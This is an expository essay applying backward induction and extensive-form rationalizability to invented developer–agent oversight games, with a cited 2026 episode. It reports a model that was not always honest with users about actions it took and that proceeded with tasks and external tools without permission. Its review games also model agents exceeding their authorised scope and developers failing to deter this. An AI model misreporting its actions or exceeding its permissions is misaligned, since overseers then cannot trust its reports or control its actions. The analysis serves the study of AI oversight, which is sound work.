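# Backward induction and extensive-form rationalizability in staged oversight games between a developer and an AI agent

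## What is a sequential oversight game, and what does it mean to solve one?

A sequential oversight game is a game-theoretic model of how a developer supervises an AI agent over several steps. The agent is software that carries out tasks with some freedom in how it does them. The developer is the company or team that builds the agent and decides what it may do. The developer reviews the agent's work, approves or refuses it, deploys the agent and may restrict it later. Between those decisions, the agent makes its own choices, such as whether to ask for more access or work with what it has. Each side's best choice depends on what the other will do next, and game theory is the study of such situations.

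Game theorists have several methods for working out how such an interaction ends when both sides choose well, and two of them fit games that unfold in stages. *Backward induction* starts from the last move and works back to the first, selecting each player's best option given what follows. In *extensive-form rationalizability*, the players interpret each move they observe, as far as they can, as a rational opponent's choice, and form their expectations accordingly. Whether either method singles out one ending for a staged oversight process depends on details such as who sees which move and whether a player is ever indifferent between two endings.

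### Staged review at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI went through several such stages with one family of models in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, placed the model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had received that designation, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would first release the model to a small group of organisations, monitor how it performed, and widen access once the company was confident that the model helped defenders more than it helped attackers.

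OpenAI had planned to release the next update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled it on 28 September after internal testing and confirmed the decision that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* gives the fullest account of the reasons, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times used external tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.

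The developer's side of this story already looks like a game tree: test the model, then withhold or release it, then release it to a few users under observation or to everybody. The story also shows why a developer doesn't refuse every request for more latitude. Jain told the Journal that safety work involves a trade-off, because a model that stays strictly within its authorised scope may also give up on a task as soon as it meets friction. The agent's side fits less well, because game-theoretic analysis assumes that players anticipate later moves, and nothing in these reports indicates that GPT-6.1 Astra considered what OpenAI would do afterwards when it acted as it did in the tests.

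### The parts of a game

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) defines the simplest case. A game consists of a set of players, a finite tree whose branches are the possible moves, a rule that assigns each branching point to the player who moves there, and a number for each player at every end point. These numbers are *payoffs*, and a higher number means that the player prefers that ending. A game described this way is in *extensive form*. An AI agent's payoffs only record a ranking of endings that its choices are supposed to follow, and they don't imply that the agent has wishes or feelings.

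The games in Apt and Simon's tutorial have *perfect information*, meaning that players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Many oversight problems lack this feature, so their trees also need *information sets*, which are groups of points that the player moving there cannot tell apart. Suppose a developer must decide whether to deploy an agent without knowing whether it exceeded its permissions during a trial. The tree has a point for each possibility, and the two points form one information set, so the developer must make the same choice at both. Under perfect information, every information set contains a single point.

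A *strategy* names a move for every point (or, with hidden moves, every information set) at which the player might have to act, including points that the strategy itself rules out. For example, if an agent intends never to ask for wider permissions, its strategy must still specify what it would do in the middle of a trial of those permissions. Apt and Simon call this usual definition "overdefined" and also describe a *reduced strategy*, which leaves out moves that the player's own earlier choices exclude. The full definition is useful for analyzing what would happen after an unexpected move.

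One strategy for each player determines a single path through the tree, and the end point of that path is the *outcome*. Apt and Simon instead define the outcome as the payoffs at that end point, which is equivalent whenever different end points have different payoffs. They also assume that each player tries to maximize its own payoff and that the players have *common knowledge* of the game and of each other's rationality, meaning that everybody knows these things, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on.

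### The permission game

In a small invented example, an agent has finished a piece of work and can either hand it in as usual or ask for wider permissions. The game has at most four moves, and each player sees all earlier moves. Payoffs are written as (agent, developer).

| Move | Player | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | Submit the work for routine review: the game ends at (3,4) | Request wider permissions: go to move 2 |
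| 2 | Developer | Refuse: the game ends at (1,2) | Open a trial: go to move 3 |
| 3 | Agent | Withdraw: the game ends at (2,1) | Apply for full deployment: go to move 4 |
| 4 | Developer | Deploy with monitoring: the game ends at (0,3) | Deploy without monitoring: the game ends at (4,0) |

The numbers are assumed, not measured from any real system or company, and only the order in which they rank the five endings matters. The agent is assumed to care about latitude. It likes unmonitored deployment best and routine review second, and it likes full deployment under close monitoring least, even less than a plain refusal. The developer likes routine review best and finds monitored deployment acceptable. It would rather refuse at once than run a trial that comes to nothing, and it likes unmonitored deployment least. Other agents and developers would have other rankings, which would require a new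 analysis.

Each player has two points at which it may have to move and two options at each, so each has four strategies, and there are sixteen ways to pair them. In reduced strategies each player has three, which gives a table small enough to read:

| | Refuse | Open a trial, then monitor | Open a trial, then do not monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Submit** | (3,4) | (3,4) | (3,4) |
| **Request, then withdraw** | (1,2) | (2,1) | (2,1) |
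| **Request, then apply** | (1,2) | (0,3) | (4,0) |

### Why Nash equilibrium is too weak

The best-known way to solve a game is to look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing only its own strategy. In games with several stages, a Nash equilibrium can include plans that make no sense.

The following pair of plans in the permission game is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. The agent submits its work for routine review, and would apply for full deployment if it ever found itself in a trial. The developer refuses any request, and would deploy without monitoring if it ever had to decide on full deployment. The agent gets 3, and would get only 1 by making a request. The developer gets 4 whatever it plans, because its turn never comes.

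At the last move, the plan has the developer deploy without monitoring, which gives it 0. Deploying with monitoring would give it 3, so it would not follow the plan if its turn came. Other parts of the equilibrium depend on the plan being followed there. The agent does better by applying than by withdrawing only if the developer then leaves it unmonitored, which gives the agent 4 rather than 2. With monitoring, it would get 0. Given that the agent would apply, the developer does best by refusing a trial only because it expects to deploy without monitoring later. If it monitored at the end, opening a trial would give it 3 instead of the 2 it gets by refusing. Nash's condition does not rule this out, because changing a plan at a point that play never reaches changes nobody's payoff.

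In the permission game, every Nash equilibrium ends in routine review, so the flaw affects only the players' plans and not the outcome. A request gives the agent more than 3 only if the game can end in unmonitored deployment. That requires some chance of reaching move 4, but whenever there is such a chance, the developer's best response is to monitor. A request would therefore leave the agent worse off, so no equilibrium includes one, even if the players can randomise.

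In other games, Nash equilibria can lead to different outcomes. This happens in a two-move version of the example with new payoffs. The agent submits (3,4) or makes a request, after which the developer either grants a limited trial (4,3) or scraps the agent (0,1). In one Nash equilibrium, the agent submits because it expects to be scrapped if it makes a request. In another, the agent makes the request and the developer grants the trial. The first equilibrium depends entirely on a threat that would lower the developer's payoff by 2 if carried out. The developer might want the agent to believe this threat, but nothing in the game gives the agent a reason to.

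The ultimatum game, which Apt and Simon work through, shows how many outcomes such threats can support. One player proposes how to split 100 units, in whole numbers, and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. Every possible split is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, because the second player can plan to reject anything worse for itself. There is also a Nash equilibrium that ends in rejection, with nothing for either player. Reinhard Selten's remedy was to require that the strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every *subgame*, that is, in every part of the tree that makes up a game by itself. Strategies that meet this requirement form a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. The ultimatum game has only two: the proposer keeps 100 and the other player accepts everything, or the proposer keeps 99 and the other player rejects only a proposal that would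 leave it with nothing.

### One outcome, many strategies

Nash equilibrium and subgame-perfect equilibrium are both *solution concepts*, which are rules that pick out, for any game of a certain class, the strategies or outcomes that fit some assumption about how the players reason. To solve a game is to apply such a rule. The solution therefore depends on the rule, and people who disagree about how a game "really" ends usually disagree about which assumption about the players' reasoning is right.

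Some of these assumptions are weaker than equilibrium. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* traces the difference between Nash equilibrium and *rationalizability* to the common prior, a single probability assessment from which all players start. Rationalizability does not require a common prior. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief that gives weight only to rationalizable strategies of the other players. Two players may therefore each act reasonably and still be wrong about each other. Extensive-form rationalizability extends this idea to games with stages, where players can also learn from what they have seen.

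If a solution concept leaves one strategy for each player, it leaves one outcome, but it can also leave one outcome when several strategies remain. In the permission game, six of the sixteen pairs of full strategies are Nash equilibria. In these six, the agent submits, with either plan for move 3, and the developer has any plan except to open a trial and then deploy without monitoring. All six end at (3,4). Because Nash equilibrium allows exactly one outcome here, the game has a *determinate outcome* under that concept, although it does not have determinate strategies.

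Apt and Simon's version of the centipede game has the same feature on a larger scale. Two players take turns choosing to stop or continue, for up to six turns in total. Each player has eight full strategies, and several pairs of these strategies are Nash equilibria. In every equilibrium the first player stops at once, so the payoffs are always 1 and 0. The equilibria differ only in what the players would have done later.

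A determinate outcome is enough for anyone who wants to know how an oversight process ends, and it is the more sensible thing to ask for. Two solution concepts can agree on the outcome even when they disagree about what each side would do after a move that neither expects. That disagreement still matters to a developer that has to write down in advance how it will treat a request for wider permissions. The developer needs an answer in case the request arrives, and the six equilibria include both refusing it and opening a trial.

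### Which concepts published oversight models use

Researchers who model AI oversight as a game have mostly taken their solution concept from the structure of their model. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The human has private knowledge of how good the action is, and the robot chooses the best option given its beliefs about the action's value. This is Bayesian reasoning, in which a player who does not know the other's payoffs assigns probabilities to them and maximises its own expected payoff. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic because it treated the human as an irrational player. They instead modelled the human as a rational player with a random utility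 function, which let them compute the robot's best action for arbitrary beliefs.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) also involves private information, now possibly on both sides, but its standard is *optimal joint play*, the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff. In one example, an assistant helps a human delete files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system its code suits, but only the human knows which version is running. The best pair in which the assistant always waits for approval has an expected payoff of 1. The best pair overall, in which the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, has an expected payoff of 7/4. Pairs can be ranked this way because the human and the assistant receive the same payoff. In the permission game, the agent's favourite ending is the developer's worst, so no pair of strategies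 is best for both.

When the players' interests conflict or are only partly shared, modellers use equilibrium concepts. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) have the agent and the human move simultaneously and look for Nash equilibria. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a repeated interaction in which the AI's choice to act or to ask becomes public in every round, and both sides then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) is the closest to the permission game. It defines a "subgame-perfect oversight equilibrium" and proves by backward induction that one exists. In this equilibrium, the monitor's policy is optimal at every feasible point of oversight, including those that play does not reach, and the agent's policy is a best response to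 it.

We found no oversight model that applies extensive-form rationalizability. We therefore have to derive its consequences for oversight by applying general theorems about extensive-form games to small examples like the permission game.

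## What does backward induction predict, and when is the prediction unique?

Backward induction begins at the decision points where every option ends the game. At each one, it selects the option with the highest payoff for the player who moves there, then replaces the decision point with that option's payoffs. The procedure repeats on the shortened tree until it has covered the first move. The selected options form a full strategy for each player.

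In the permission game, move 4 is the only decision point at which both options end the game, so the calculation starts there.

| Move | Player | Payoffs the player compares | Selected option | Payoffs carried back (agent, developer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developer | 3 with monitoring, 0 without | Deploy with monitoring | (0,3) |
| 3 | Agent | 2 for withdrawing, 0 for applying | Withdraw | (2,1) |
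| 2 | Developer | 2 for refusing, 1 for a trial | Refuse | (1,2) |
| 1 | Agent | 3 for submitting, 1 for requesting | Submit for routine review | (3,4) |

Backward induction predicts routine review. All six Nash equilibria of the game also end there, but only one survives backward induction. In that equilibrium, the agent submits and would withdraw from a trial, while the developer would refuse a request and would monitor any full deployment. The developer would refuse because it expects the agent to withdraw from a trial, which would leave the developer with a payoff of 1 instead of 2. The possibility of unmonitored deployment doesn't affect this decision, because the developer would never choose it.

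Changing one payoff at the end of the tree can change choices all the way back to the start. Suppose the agent minds monitoring less, so monitored deployment is worth 2.5 to it instead of 0. The agent would then apply during a trial, and the developer, expecting a payoff of 3, would open one if asked. The agent still submits its work, because submitting is worth 3 to it and monitored deployment only 2.5. The outcome therefore stays the same, even though the developer's answer to a request has changed. If monitored deployment is worth 3.5 to the agent, the agent makes the request, the developer opens a trial, the agent applies, and the game ends in monitored deployment.

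### Existence

Backward induction always produces a result in a finite game with perfect information, because a player with finitely many options always has a best one. If several options tie for best, the procedure can select any of them. Apt and Simon prove that the different possible selections generate exactly the game's subgame-perfect equilibria. The order in which the procedure handles separate branches doesn't matter. The ultimatum game with whole numbers has two subgame-perfect equilibria because it has one tie, at the proposal that leaves the second player with nothing whether it accepts or rejects.

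Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, trace the first proof by backward induction to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, although textbooks often credit the existence result to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. They went back to the German original and found that most modern versions of "Zermelo's theorem" are only partly connected with it. Zermelo studied games between two players with strictly opposed interests, and he allowed play to go on forever. He asked what it means for a position to be winning, and how many moves a player in such a position needs to force the win. He answered that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. His argument relied on the fact that the winner need not let a position repeat, and did not use backward induction. According to Schwalbe and Walker, Harold Kuhn first linked Zermelo with induction in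 1953.

Kuhn used backward induction to construct a Nash equilibrium for every finite game of this kind. His result matters for oversight games because it doesn't require the players to have opposed interests. In 1965, Selten named the equilibria constructed this way subgame-perfect.

Backward induction doesn't require numerical payoffs. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, replaced payoffs with arbitrary preferences between outcomes and gave a computer-checked proof that a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists in every such game exactly when the preferences contain no cycles. A player with a cycle prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever of the three it picks, it has a reason to switch. This could affect a developer that decides by committee, since majority voting can produce a cycle even when each member has a consistent ranking.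 Gaps in a ranking are less serious. If a player cannot compare some outcomes, one can complete its ranking in any way that avoids cycles and then apply backward induction. The result is still an equilibrium under the original preferences, because a player with fewer preferences has fewer reasons to deviate.

### Uniqueness

A *relevant tie* is a pair of different outcomes that are equally good for the player whose move separates them. Without such ties, the prediction is unique:

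*A finite game with perfect information and no relevant ties has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, and therefore exactly one backward-induction outcome.*

The proof rests on a way of splitting a game at its first move. Each option at that move leads to a smaller game. A combination of strategies is subgame-perfect in the whole game if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is subgame-perfect in each of the smaller games.
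2. The first player chooses the option whose continuation gives it the highest payoff.

Both conditions are necessary, because the smaller games are subgames of the whole and a first player that violated the second condition could gain by changing its first move alone. They are also sufficient. Suppose both hold and the first player switches to another strategy, which leads into one of the smaller games. The first condition implies that it gets no more there than it would by following its original plan in that smaller game, and the second implies that this is no more than it already gets. Any other player can affect only the smaller game that play enters, and the first condition rules out a gain there.

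The theorem now follows by induction on the length of the longest path through the tree. A game with no moves has exactly one combination of strategies, the empty one. For a longer game, assume that the theorem holds for all shorter ones. The smaller games after the first move have no relevant ties either, so each has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, which leads to one end point. The first player's move separates any two of these end points, so that player's payoffs at the two must differ. One first move is therefore strictly better for the first player than all the others. By the two conditions, a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole game must combine that move with the unique equilibria of the smaller games, so there is exactly one.

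Apt and Simon prove the theorem the same way but define a game without relevant ties more strictly. At each of a player's decision points, they require that player's payoffs to differ across all endings still reachable, even those separated only by an opponent's later move. Suppose a developer can refuse a request with or without a written explanation, and the difference matters to the developer but not to the agent. Apt and Simon's condition excludes this game, although the proof never compares the agent's payoffs from the two refusals. The permission game meets both conditions because neither player is indifferent between any two of its five endings.

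### What each assumption contributes

The proof uses finiteness to ensure that the game has a last move and that the first player has a best option. Apt and Simon (2021), in *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, separate these two requirements by studying games in which every play ends but a player may have infinitely many options. An ultimatum game where the proposer can claim any real number from 0 to 100 has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer claims 100 and the other player accepts every proposal. If the rules exclude 0 and 100, there is no equilibrium of this kind. The second player always gets something and so accepts any proposal, which means the proposer can improve on every claim by asking for slightly more. Without relevant ties, a game in this class still has at most one subgame-perfect equilibrium, and one is guaranteed to exist if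 the game has only finitely many different outcomes.

The proof assumes that players observe every move, so it can treat what follows each option as a separate game. Suppose instead that an agent either stays within its permissions or exceeds them, and the developer must decide whether to audit without seeing which it did. The developer's best choice depends on how likely the agent is to have exceeded its permissions, and the agent's choice depends on whether it expects an audit. Backward induction doesn't work here because it has to determine the developer's move before the agent's.

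The absence of ties makes the best option unique. If the developer valued a failed trial at 2, the same as a refusal, the permission game would have two subgame-perfect equilibria. A request would give the agent 1 in one equilibrium and 2 in the other. The agent would submit its work in both, so this tie does not change the outcome, although other ties do.

### Three rounds of review

Oversight usually involves a series of decisions. In an invented example, a developer reviews the same agent repeatedly. In each round, the agent either keeps to its authorised scope or exceeds it. If it keeps to its scope, the round ends with payoffs of 1 for the agent and 5 for the developer. If it exceeds its scope, the developer sees this and either tolerates it, which gives both players 2, or rolls back the agent's work, which gives both 0. Rolling back also hurts the developer, who loses whatever was useful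 in the work.

With a single round, the developer would tolerate a violation because it gets 2 from tolerating and 0 from a rollback. The agent anticipates this and exceeds its scope, because it then gets 2 instead of 1. The developer would like to threaten a rollback, but the developer has no reason to carry out the threat once the agent has acted.

Repetition would help if a rollback in an early round discouraged later violations. Suppose there are three rounds, weighted 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so that both players care somewhat less about later rounds. This tree has 27 end points, and each player has 13 points at which it may have to move. The calculation is still short, because payoffs from earlier rounds are settled before a player moves and add the same amount to both of its options. The table therefore counts only payoffs from the current round onwards.

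| Round | Developer, after a violation | Agent | Each player's total from this round on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Tolerate 1.62, roll back 0 | Exceed 1.62, keep to scope 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 2 | Tolerate 3.42, roll back 1.62 | Exceed 3.42, keep to scope 2.52 | 3.42 |
| 1 | Tolerate 5.42, roll back 3.42 | Exceed 5.42, keep to scope 4.42 | 5.42 |

The agent exceeds its scope in every round, and the developer tolerates it every time. The developer ends up with 5.42. If the threat of a rollback had worked in all three rounds, the developer would have received 5 × 2.71 = 13.55.

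Rolling back in early rounds does not deter later violations because of what happens in the last round. In round 3, the developer tolerates a violation whatever has happened before, since no round follows that a rollback could influence. The agent therefore exceeds its scope in round 3 even after two rollbacks. Since nothing in round 2 can change round 3, the developer has no more reason to roll back in round 2 than in a one-round game, and the same then applies to round 1.

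The developer's difficulty arises because it decides whether to roll back only after a violation. If it could install an automatic rollback before round 1 that it could not switch off, the agent would get 0 from each violation and 1 from keeping to its scope. Backward induction would then predict compliance in all three rounds. Such a mechanism would be worth up to 8.13 to the developer, the difference between 13.55 and 5.42. If the developer could override it after a violation, the original problem would return.

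### A unique solution despite ties

The theorem applies directly to the weighted game because no two of its 27 end points give either player the same total. Multiplying the weights by 100 gives 100, 90 and 81. Two totals can then be equal only if their third-round payoffs differ by a multiple of ten. Payoffs within a round never differ by more than 5, so the third-round payoffs must be the same. The same reasoning then applies to the second round and then to the first.

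Without the weights, the game has many relevant ties. An agent that stays within its scope in all three rounds gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. It also gets 3 if it exceeds its scope in round 1 and the developer tolerates it, stays within scope in round 2, and exceeds its scope again in round 3, where the developer rolls back its work. The agent's first move separates these two paths, so they form a relevant tie, but the developer gets 15 from the first path and 7 from the second. The developer also has ties. If the agent exceeds its scope in rounds 1 and 3 but not in round 2, the developer gets 7 whether it tolerates the first violation and rolls back the second, or rolls back the first and tolerates the second.

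The backward-induction solution is still unique. The procedure never compares these pairs, because each contains at least one choice that it has already rejected. At each decision point, the two options it compares have the same continuation, so the comparison is 2 against 0 for the developer and 2 against 1 for the agent. In the solution, the agent exceeds its scope three times, the developer tolerates it three times, and each gets 6. The argument works for any finite number of rounds and any positive weights. The absence of relevant ties is sufficient for a unique solution, but this game shows that it is not necessary.

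### The chain-store paradox

The payoffs of the review round come from Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox*, in which a chain store has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter the market, and each sees what happened before. A competitor that stays out gets 1 and leaves the chain store with 5. If the competitor enters, both get 2 when the chain store accepts the competition and 0 when it starts a price war.

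Selten's game has 20 competitors that each decide once, while the review game has one agent that decides in every round. This doesn't affect the backward-induction argument, which requires only that nothing a player does now can change the later rounds. In Selten's game, backward induction predicts that all 20 competitors enter and the chain store accepts each one, getting 40 in total.

Hardly anyone would advise a real chain store to do this. If it fought the first three competitors and the others then stayed away, it would earn 5 in each remaining town, or 85 in total. Even if it took eleven price wars to deter the other nine competitors, it would earn 45, which is still more than 40. Selten found no mistake in the backward-induction argument but concluded that well-informed players could not be expected to follow it, and this conflict is the paradox. He proposed that it arises from limits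 on human rationality. In his theory, people make decisions at three levels, and someone may understand the rational solution at one level but act on a decision reached at another.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued instead that a player should assign its own probabilities to every later choice and then use backward induction to find its best move, as in a one-person decision problem. In the last round of the review game, an agent that assigns probability *p* to a rollback expects 2(1 − *p*) from a violation and 1 from compliance, so it complies if *p* is above one half. If the developer can raise *p* by rolling back in round 1, doing so may increase its total payoff. The rollback lowers the developer's payoff by 2, while compliance in the two remaining rounds would bring in 3 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 5.13 more than tolerated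 violations.

Rosenthal's proposal makes deterrence possible, but its prediction depends on probabilities that the game doesn't specify. In the original argument, *p* is zero because the agent knows the developer's payoffs and is certain that the developer will act on them. In reputation models, the agent is instead unsure of the developer's payoffs. A separate question is whether rational players must keep the original certainty after seeing a rollback that it ruled out.

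### When no round is known to be the last

Backward induction also loses its grip if the reviews have no last round. Suppose that they continue indefinitely and that each round has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, as in the three-round game. The players could then follow these plans:

- The agent keeps to its scope, and the developer rolls back any violation.
- If the developer ever tolerates a violation, the agent exceeds its scope in every later round and the developer always tolerates it.

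These plans are subgame-perfect if no player can gain by departing from its plan at any single point and returning to it afterwards. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, lists this single-deviation test as the standard check for discounted repeated games. Suppose the agent has just exceeded its scope for the first time. If the developer rolls back, it gets 0 now and 5 in every later round, for a total of 45. If it tolerates the violation, it gets 2 now and 2 in every later round, for a total of 20. The developer therefore rolls back, and the agent, expecting this, complies because it would get 10 from compliance and 9 from a violation. Once the developer has tolerated a violation, both players repeat the solution of the one-round game, and neither can gain by deviating.

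Deterrence can therefore work in every round if there is no last round. The developer gets 50, instead of the 20 it would get under constant violations. The threat of a rollback is now credible because the developer has something to lose by not carrying it out.

Deterrence is possible even if later rounds count for much less than earlier ones. If each round has δ times the weight of the one before, rolling back is at least as good as tolerating when 5δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.4. We can also read δ as the probability that another round will take place. Deterrence is then possible at δ = 0.4, where the expected number of rounds is less than two, but not in a game with a thousand rounds and a known end.

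But the old solution is still subgame perfect, because neither player has a reason to change if the agent exceeds its scope in every round and the developer always tolerates it. The indefinite game therefore has at least two subgame-perfect outcomes. It has many more by the *folk theorem*, a family of results about which average payoffs players can sustain when they are patient enough. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for subgame-perfect equilibrium in games where players move simultaneously in each round. In a review round the players take turns, and *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (Wen, 2002) extends the result to such rounds.

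To apply Wen's theorem, one needs the lowest payoff to which each player can hold the other. The developer can hold the agent to 1 by rolling back every violation, since the agent can always comply. The agent can hold the developer to 2 by always exceeding its scope, since the developer can always tolerate this. The possible average payoffs are all the mixtures of the three results of a round, namely (1,5), (2,2) and (0,0). For this game, the folk theorem then takes the following form:

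*If both players are patient enough, every mixture of (1,5), (2,2) and (0,0) that gives the agent more than 1 and the developer more than 2 is the average payoff of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.*

On a graph of the two payoffs, these mixtures fill the triangle with corners (1,5), (2,2) and (1,2), excluding the two sides where a player gets only its minimum. Full deterrence, at (1,5), is just outside the theorem because the agent gets exactly 1, but the plans above show directly that it is an equilibrium. The theorem covers a pattern in which the agent complies in nine rounds out of ten and the developer tolerates a violation in the tenth, with average payoffs of 1.1 and 4.7. It also covers much worse patterns. In one, the agent complies in only 20% of rounds, while the developer tolerates violations in 55% and rolls them back in 25%. The average payoffs are then 1.3 and 2.1, and a different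 equilibrium would give both players more.

Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with a simple method of supporting cooperation in repeated games, in which the players punish any deviation by returning to the equilibrium of the one-round game forever. This works if both players prefer cooperation to that equilibrium. It would not produce full deterrence in the review game, because the agent gets 2 in that equilibrium and only 1 when it complies, so the developer would be rewarding violations. The developer has to punish the agent with a rollback instead, and the threat of returning to constant violations deters the developer from deviating.

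The players also don't need to know exactly how patient they are, because the same plans work for every δ in [0.4, 1). In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study equilibria in which the same strategies remain optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors. They prove that a folk theorem still holds under this requirement if the players observe each other's actions perfectly. The requirement is much more restrictive if they observe only noisy public signals.

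Uncertainty about the last round has these effects only if no upper limit on the number of rounds is common knowledge. Suppose that after each review another follows with probability 0.9, up to a commonly known maximum of fifty. If round 50 takes place, both players know that it is the last, so the developer tolerates a violation. Play in round 49 then has no influence on round 50, and the argument runs back to round 1. An agent with a fixed retirement date would be in this position, even if the developer might withdraw it earlier.

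Players can lack a commonly known limit on the game's length even when each of them knows that the game is finite. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) studies the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. One player learns the true number of rounds and the other receives a number that is five too low, and neither knows which of them has the true one. A player that receives 10 knows that there will be 10 or 15 rounds. If there are 15, its opponent has received 15 and thinks that there may be 20. An opponent with 20 would consider 25 possible, and so on. Each player can put a limit on the length of the game, but no such limit is common knowledge. As a result, defection throughout and cooperation until the second-last round are both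 subgame-perfect outcomes.

*Cooperation in Repeated Games When the Number of Stages is not Commonly Known* (Neyman 1999) proves that the departure from common knowledge can be far smaller than this. The players in its model always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin. With probability close to 1, they know it exactly, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for a number of levels that grows with the length of the game. Even so, subgame-perfect equilibria of the finitely repeated game can approximate any feasible outcome of the one-shot game that gives each player at least what it can secure for itself.

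## What does extensive-form rationalizability predict, and why does it reach the same outcome?

Backward induction ignores how play reached a decision point. In the permission game, the developer refuses a request because it looks only at what the agent would do next. But an agent that makes a request has just given up a routine review worth 3 to it, and the developer might want to know why. *Forward induction* means inferring a player's later behaviour from the moves it has already made. Extensive-form rationalizability (EFR) turns this idea into a solution concept.

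David Pearce introduced EFR in 1984 as a procedure for eliminating strategies. His definition was hard to interpret, and Battigalli (1997) restated it in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games* as a theory of what players believe as the game unfolds. Recent papers call the concept *strong rationalizability*. Battigalli and Catonini (2026) point out in *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward-Induction Reasoning* that its several versions are equivalent.

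### Conjectures and hypotheses

A player's *conjecture* is a probability distribution over the other player's strategies. It *reaches* an information set if at least one strategy with positive probability allows play to get there. A player has a conjecture for each of its information sets, and Battigalli calls the whole collection a *consistent updating system* if it meets two conditions:

1. The conjecture at each information set reaches that information set.
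2. The player keeps a conjecture until play arrives at an information set that the conjecture does not reach.

Heifetz and Perea (2015) explain in *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability* that the second condition amounts to Bayesian updating. An observation rules out some strategies and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Without this condition, an agent could request wider permissions because it expected unmonitored deployment, then withdraw from the trial because it now expected monitoring, even though the developer had done nothing surprising. The agent would get a payoff of 2 when it could have had 3 for certain.

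EFR is a sequence of shrinking sets of strategies, R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on. R(0) contains every strategy. For *n* ≥ 1, a strategy belongs to R(*n*) if some consistent updating system meets these two requirements:

- At each of the player's information sets, the conjecture uses only opponent strategies from the latest of the sets R(0), …, R(*n* − 1) that still has a strategy reaching it.
- At each information set that the strategy itself allows play to reach, the strategy is a best response to the conjecture there.

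A finite game has finitely many strategies, so the sets stop shrinking after some round. The strategies that remain are the extensive-form rationalizable ones.

The sets form a hierarchy of hypotheses about the opponent. Under R(0), the opponent might do anything. Under R(1), it makes the best choice given some expectations, however strange. Under R(2), it also believes the other side is rational for as long as the observed moves allow. A player who sees an unexpected move adopts the strongest hypothesis that still fits the moves so far. Holding a hypothesis until the moves rule it out is called *strong belief*, and the next section covers what it requires of the players.

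Pearce's original procedure looks less demanding because it compares a strategy only with others that survived the previous round. Battigalli proved that both definitions leave the same strategies after every round, so we can compute EFR by elimination and still interpret the result as a theory of beliefs.

### The permission game, round by round

| | Agent's remaining strategies | Developer's remaining strategies |
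|---|---|---|
| Start | Submit; request, then withdraw; request, then apply | Refuse; open a trial, then monitor; open a trial, then do not monitor |
| After round 1 | Submit; request, then apply | Refuse; open a trial, then monitor |
| After round 2 | Submit | Open a trial, then monitor |

Round 1 eliminates "request, then withdraw" because it earns the agent at most 2, while routine review earns 3. "Request, then apply" survives because it earns 4 if the developer deploys without monitoring. It earns at most 1 otherwise, so the agent would make the request only if it gave unmonitored deployment a probability of at least two thirds. Round 1 also eliminates "open a trial, then do not monitor", because the developer would get 0 instead of 3 at the last move. Refusing survives because a developer that expects the agent to withdraw would get 2 by refusing and 1 by opening a trial.

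In round 2, the developer can explain a request only as part of the agent's plan to apply for full deployment. Opening a trial then leads to monitored deployment and gives the developer 3, while refusing gives 2, which eliminates refusal. In the same round, the agent stops expecting unmonitored deployment. A request followed by an application would earn the agent 1 or 0, so it submits its work.

Nothing changes in round 3. None of the agent's strategies remaining in R(2) includes a request, so the developer interprets a request using R(1) instead. Under R(1), a request still implies that the agent plans to apply, so the developer keeps its plan to open a trial.

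EFR predicts routine review, with payoffs (3,4), as backward induction does. But if the agent made a request, the developer would open a trial under EFR and refuse under backward induction. Each plan forms a Nash equilibrium with an agent that submits, so both equilibria are among the six found earlier.

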